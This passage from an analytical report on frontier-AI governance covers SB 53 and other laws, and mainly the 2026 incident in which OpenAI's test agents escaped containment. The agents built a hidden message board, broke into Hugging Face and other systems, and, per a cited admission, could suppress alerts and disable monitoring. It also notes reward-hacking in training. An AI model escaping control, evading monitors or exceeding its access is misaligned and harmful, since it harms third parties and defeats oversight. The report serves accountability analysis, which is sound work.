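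The law changed what OpenAI published. OpenAI says it wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match regulatory requirements, and the document added a category for loss of control. It is hard to say how much of this change was due to California and how much to the EU. If the Midas Project is right that OpenAI did not then publish the tiers, the case also shows the limits of a legal duty.

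Companies may also promise less when their promises are enforceable. SB 53 lets a company rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification, so removing a burdensome promise carries less legal risk than breaking it. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, though there is no evidence that the law influenced the decision.

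The strongest sign that the prospect of law steers developers came in June 2026, when OpenAI agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 without being ordered to. Two weeks earlier, a government export control directive had led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The Senate's failed bills, by contrast, have no traceable effect on any model.

### Laws that can stop a release

| | What it can require | Largest penalty | Can it halt a release? |
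|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publication, incident reports, and compliance with the company's own framework | $1 million per violation | Not directly |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million | Not directly |
| AI Act (EU) | Testing and reduction of systemic risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
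| FTC's general powers | An end to unfair or deceptive practices | Usually none until a company breaks an order | Possibly, through an order |

A company could bind itself under SB 53 by writing that it will not release a model above some threshold. Releasing such a model would then be illegal, but the law's only penalty would be a fine.

On 12 November four private groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under an older law, California's unfair competition law, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). That is a lot to ask of one judge applying a consumer law. A narrower order, such as one requiring better containment during tests, seems more plausible.

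California's legislators have also begun to consider powers to impose a halt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes bills introduced on 7 December. AB 1 would build on SB 53. SB 27 would cap the share of computing power that companies use for AI research and development, delay the use of new models for that work, and potentially limit how fast capabilities advance. A third bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium. Mowshowitz supports SB 27 but writes that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it poorly or too aggressively. If either SB 27 or SB 11 looks likely to pass, companies will have far more reason to offer voluntary restraint than SB 53 gave them.

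### A partial effect so far

SB 53 changed what OpenAI published, but no release decision is known to have depended on it. The RAISE Act has not taken effect, and the effects of the EU's powers and the FTC's subpoenas are unknown. The prospect of new legislation has steered companies less than existing powers that officials were willing to use, most of which were created for other purposes.

The missing risk tiers offer the easiest test of SB 53. If the attorney general sued over them and OpenAI's next report included all four, that would show the law can enforce disclosure. A harder test would be a company that released a model without a safeguard its framework required. If the company paid the fine and kept selling the model, SB 53 would have added a modest cost to breaking the commitment without enforcing it.

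There would be stronger evidence if the European Commission ordered a developer to restrict a frontier model until it fixed a fault. If the developer complied and its rivals then strengthened their own safeguards before launch without being ordered to, the prospect of law, or the "shadow of hierarchy", would be steering them. If the developer instead withdrew from Europe and sold the same model elsewhere, that influence would be limited to the European market.

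## Who answers when something goes wrong?

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into computer systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. The attack is a good test of accountability in frontier AI because companies, evaluators, states and the federal government all became involved afterwards. Bovens defines accountability as requiring someone who can demand an explanation, question it and impose a consequence. For most of that ten-week period, there is no sign that anyone outside OpenAI knew anything had gone wrong.

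### From the first note to the public announcement

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August. The 27 June alarm comes from OpenAI's longer technical report, as cited in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Who is known to have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a note for other agents in an internal software service, which they gradually turned into a message board | Nobody at first |
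| 26 May | An agent reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw signs of this and of the message board in late May |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to the message board | On-call staff, who decided that the test could continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity brought the service down. Staff rebuilt it, which erased the message board, and the agents made a new one | The security team, which did not yet understand what the message board meant |
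| 10–12 July | Agents found Hugging Face users' login details on the public internet and used them to break into its servers | Hugging Face, which announced an attack on 16 July |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI followed up an alert, began stopping the tests, linked its agents to the attack and announced this publicly | OpenAI's security staff, then everyone |

According to Axios, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also entered a system belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI itself. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

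The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, devoted its first thematic brief, published on 21 September, to the incident. According to the summary by Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel found that no human had directed the agents' individual steps. Engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The panel also warned that stopping this incident offers no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. The panel can publish such findings but cannot penalise OpenAI.

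The accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI says its own monitoring alerted it on 19 July and that it then notified Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice writes in its complaint that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Both versions may be partly right. Hugging Face had announced the attack three days before the alert, so OpenAI's staff could have known about it without realising that their own agents were responsible. The difference matters because it determines whether OpenAI's safeguard worked, though late, or whether the company relied on a victim to alert it.

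### What happened to people who raised concerns

Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* report on two employees who emailed OpenAI's top executives months before the attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

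OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. He also acknowledged that the company needed to improve faster. Staff told the *Times* that most daily security decisions fell to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey.

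If the report is accurate, OpenAI executives received a written warning and chose to put the schedule first. OpenAI would then have to explain that choice, rather than a missed warning sign that may have been an honest mistake. The executives have not had to defend the choice in any public forum. OpenAI's board could question them in private, and California's lawyers may be able to question them under oath if the state's lawsuit gets that far.

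The three safety employees OpenAI later fired had helped investigate the attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they answered the company's allegations in a public letter, and that OpenAI responded with a statement and an internal memo. If they did mishandle sensitive information, OpenAI had grounds to act, but their colleagues may still conclude that helping outsiders understand a failure is risky. Rosenbacke and colleagues want employees who object to have the same protection as workers on a Toyota production line, who can pull a cord to stop the factory and must not be punished for it.

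### The same three questions for each organisation

The table treats each organisation in turn as the one that has to answer for its conduct.

| Organisation | What did it know, and when? | Who could demand an explanation? | What consequence could follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some staff saw warning signs from late May; the company linked its agents to the attack on 20 July | Its board, state attorneys general, the FTC and the courts | Court orders, penalties, loss of profits or customers |
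| METR and Redwood Research | No known warning before 21 July; they examined the agents' behaviour afterwards | Their own boards and funders | Loss of reputation, funding or access |
| UK institute (AISI) | No known warning before 21 July | Ministers and Parliament | A smaller budget or a narrower mandate |
| US centre (CAISSI) | No known warning before 21 July | The Commerce Department, the White House and Congress | New leadership, or less money |
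| California | No known warning before 21 July; the attorney general says his office was involved "since the start" | The state legislature, the courts and voters | Defeat in court or at an election, or a change in the law |
| White House | It had previewed GPT-5.6's abilities in June, but there is no sign that it knew of the escape | Congress, the courts and voters | Hearings, adverse rulings or electoral defeat |

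More people are entitled to question OpenAI than any other party involved. California was in an unusually strong position because it already had a binding agreement with the company. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico story, reports that Bonta obtained security commitments when he cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove the attack, and it is unclear whether the committee had to review models of that kind.

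The White House had the most influence over OpenAI, but in June it used that influence to limit who could buy GPT-5.6. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol later took part in the attack, though the research model caused most of the damage. Both models were running inside OpenAI, so the restriction on customers had no effect on them.

AISI published an investigation of its July accident with Claude Mythos 5, and Parliament can question AISI about it. This makes AISI fairly accountable for its own tests but doesn't give it the power to make OpenAI explain itself.

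### What California could win

California is suing OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about its testing. The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 for each violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

As under SB 53, the size of the penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted each of the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI admitted to as one violation, the maximum would be about $200,000. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a company misled, and a million misled users would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion. An injunction might matter more than either sum, because it could change how OpenAI tests its models.

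OpenAI argues that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes Pusateri as saying that the company has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The complaint about unequal treatment has some basis, because other companies have had similar accidents, but it does not address the allegation that OpenAI misled people about how carefully it ran its tests.

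### Evidence that only the company holds

California alleges that OpenAI answered its investigators' subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The state could not check the facts for itself because the records are on OpenAI's computers.

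Anthropic's review of its own tests shows that break-ins can go unnoticed in such records. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 evaluation transcripts. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three of the break-ins by Claude models, and later a fourth.

An outside auditor would have been very unlikely to find these four incidents by sampling. If each incident filled one transcript, an auditor who read 1,000 of the 141,000 transcripts at random would have had just under a 3% chance of seeing any of them (about 4 × 1,000 ÷ 141,000). Only a search of the whole collection was likely to find them, and Anthropic decided when to search and what counted as an incident. The company deserves credit for searching and for publishing the result, but it searched only after a rival's accident had become public.

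### Forums without powers, and powers in pieces

Several organisations learned a good deal about the attack but had no authority to judge it. METR, Redwood and the UN panel could publish their findings. California's emergency office was not entitled to a report, because the state said the attack fell below SB 53's threshold.

The White House had a forum in its task force, but no fixed penalty. Companies have reason to fear what a president might do, as Anthropic learned when it had to withdraw two models in June. But they cannot know in advance which failures will bring a penalty, so they have no clear rule to follow.

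The legal powers that exist are spread across many governments. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve documents. Fifteen states then joined a coalition demanding transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The EU is also investigating, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. OpenAI's agents also took data from Australian government websites, so Australia has an interest in the case too.

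Each authority may learn a different part of what happened. The Pennsylvania announcement states that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, although the company never intended to release it. The error is small, but officials would probably have caught it if they had been sharing evidence. No one has the job that accident investigators have after a plane crash, which is to produce a single official account of what happened.

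### The people whose systems the agents entered

Hugging Face could respond publicly to the breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

Other victims have had much less of a voice. The OECD entry describes thousands of OpenAI agents taking over DseWiki, a German programming site, and posting more than 18,000 messages. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has since warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. According to the state, some of the agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. Those employees may never have dealt with OpenAI and may find out only if their employer tells them.

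No class action on behalf of the victims is publicly known. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed the first prominent lawsuit against OpenAI on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes the suit's aim as preventing a repeat of the hack. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The hacked servers belonged to Hugging Face, so the court may first have to decide whether LASST is entitled to sue over them.

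The lawsuit tests an important rule. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the suit relies partly on a California law, in force since January, that bars developers from defending themselves by arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". Without that rule, OpenAI might have argued that nobody there told the agents to attack anyone, which appears to be true.

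### Many hands

Even if a court holds OpenAI responsible, it may be unclear who inside the company should answer for the attack. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a result in different ways, it is hard to say that any one of them is responsible.

OpenAI's account describes at least five ways the company contributed to the incident. Staff chose a hacking evaluation with 898 tasks, 198 of which none of the company's models had ever solved, and the agents kept trying riskier methods instead of giving up. During training, the company had sometimes rewarded a model for cheating. It left its reasoning monitors off for these tests, though it now believes the current version of those monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached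 Hugging Face. On-call staff let the tests continue on 27 June. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May.

Thompson wanted individuals to answer for what they themselves did or failed to do. He rejected the usual alternatives of blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that, to judge people fairly, reviewers should ask whether each person disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, not just whether the decision turned out badly. On that standard, the on-call staff might have a good defence if nobody had told them about the events in May, but executives who dismissed a written warning without giving a good reason would have a weaker one.

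OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond to an alert, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This gives a particular person a deadline to act, so it would be easier to identify who had failed to do so. But OpenAI wrote the rule and will also decide whether anyone broke it.

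### Models that never leave the company

Much outside oversight begins when a company prepares to sell a model. The US government's voluntary review takes place before release, and California requires a safety report when a developer releases a new model. Neither would have covered the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI built it for internal use.

Such models may be becoming more important. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to contain or control them in tests. Many employees no longer believe their company can release its strongest models safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use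 only.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The point about internal models is more relevant here because a company's own agents can have access to its code, passwords and the systems that monitor them. According to Boone, California's complaint cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

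Keeping a model internal can protect the public from misuse by customers, but it also removes most occasions when a company has to explain itself. California's confidential summaries of internal risks and the September accord's controls on training are partial exceptions, but neither gives an outsider the right to examine an internal model or order a company to switch it off.

### How Rost rates the arrangements

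Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares accountability in frontier AI with accountability elsewhere. He rated six arrangements: sentencing software in American courts, US regulation of AI medical devices, the EU's AI Act, international nuclear inspections, the UK institute, and the voluntary commitments of frontier AI companies. He asked the same six questions about each and answered on a four-point scale:

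- Strong means that working institutions meet the requirement.
- Adequate means that they largely meet it, with minor gaps.
- Strained means that they meet it only in part, and that fixing the weaknesses would take reform.
- Failing means that they do not meet its core, and no working mechanism exists to do so.

| What Rost asked | Medical devices | UK institute | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
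| Legitimacy: could the people affected accept the reasons for decisions? | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability: do information, debate and judgement all work? | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility: can an outside body correct or halt the AI system? | Strong | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination: can the people affected contest decisions? | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
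| Subsidiarity: is authority at the level where it works best? | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience: would the arrangement survive the failure of one part? | Strained | Strained | Failing |

The medical regulator did best partly because it can recall a product. The UK institute failed on corrigibility because it can't demand access to a model or block its release. Rost also notes that if a company refuses to give the institute access before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public.

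Rost gave voluntary commitments a better score for corrigibility than he gave the UK institute, because companies can correct their own models. This is hard to accept, since his question was whether external mechanisms have the authority to correct models, and a company's own decision is not external. He concedes that another reviewer could reasonably have chosen "failing". The institute's "adequate" for accountability reflects what it publishes and its answerability to Parliament, so the rating offers little guidance on whether AI companies answer to anyone.

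Rost made every judgement himself, using a framework he designed. To test the ratings, other people would have to score the same cases without seeing his answers. Suppose a second rater agreed with him on 27 of the 36 ratings, or 75%. If chance alone would produce 30% agreement, they would score about 0.64 (45 of the remaining 70 percentage points) on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That would be respectable, though they would still differ on nine ratings.

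He also cannot tell whether voluntary commitments scored badly because frontier models are hard to understand or because the companies designed weak commitments. The Hugging Face case suggests that weak arrangements are a large part of the reason. Investigators reconstructed much of what the agents did from records of their actions and reasoning. OpenAI had the means to detect the attack earlier but had not used them on the tests.

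### Could overlapping bodies have caught it?

Defenders of decentralised governance argue that several bodies with overlapping duties can catch what a single regulator misses, and this happened after the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. SB 53 did not cover the attack, but California could use older laws on nuisance and unfair competition. METR and Redwood examined the agents' behaviour, and Anthropic searched its own records. If the only authority had been one regulator applying SB 53's definition of an incident, the official response might have ended once the attack was found to fall outside that definition.

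Before the attack, overlapping oversight was of little use because the evaluators, institutes and governments mostly depended on OpenAI to tell them about a problem. Hugging Face was different because it could monitor its own servers.

The warnings that might have prevented the attack were scattered among teams at OpenAI. Better coordination among outside bodies would not have helped unless one of them had been entitled to see those warnings. A duty to report escapes that have not yet hurt anyone could have given an outside body that access. Staff had seen unauthorised internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face.

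Victims could be another independent source of warning. The agents also entered systems at the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. If either noticed something strange, a single place to report it would have helped, because someone there could have compared the reports. The early-warning system that the White House's task force is planning would carry alerts from AI companies to the government, but nothing announced so far would let hacked organisations send their own.
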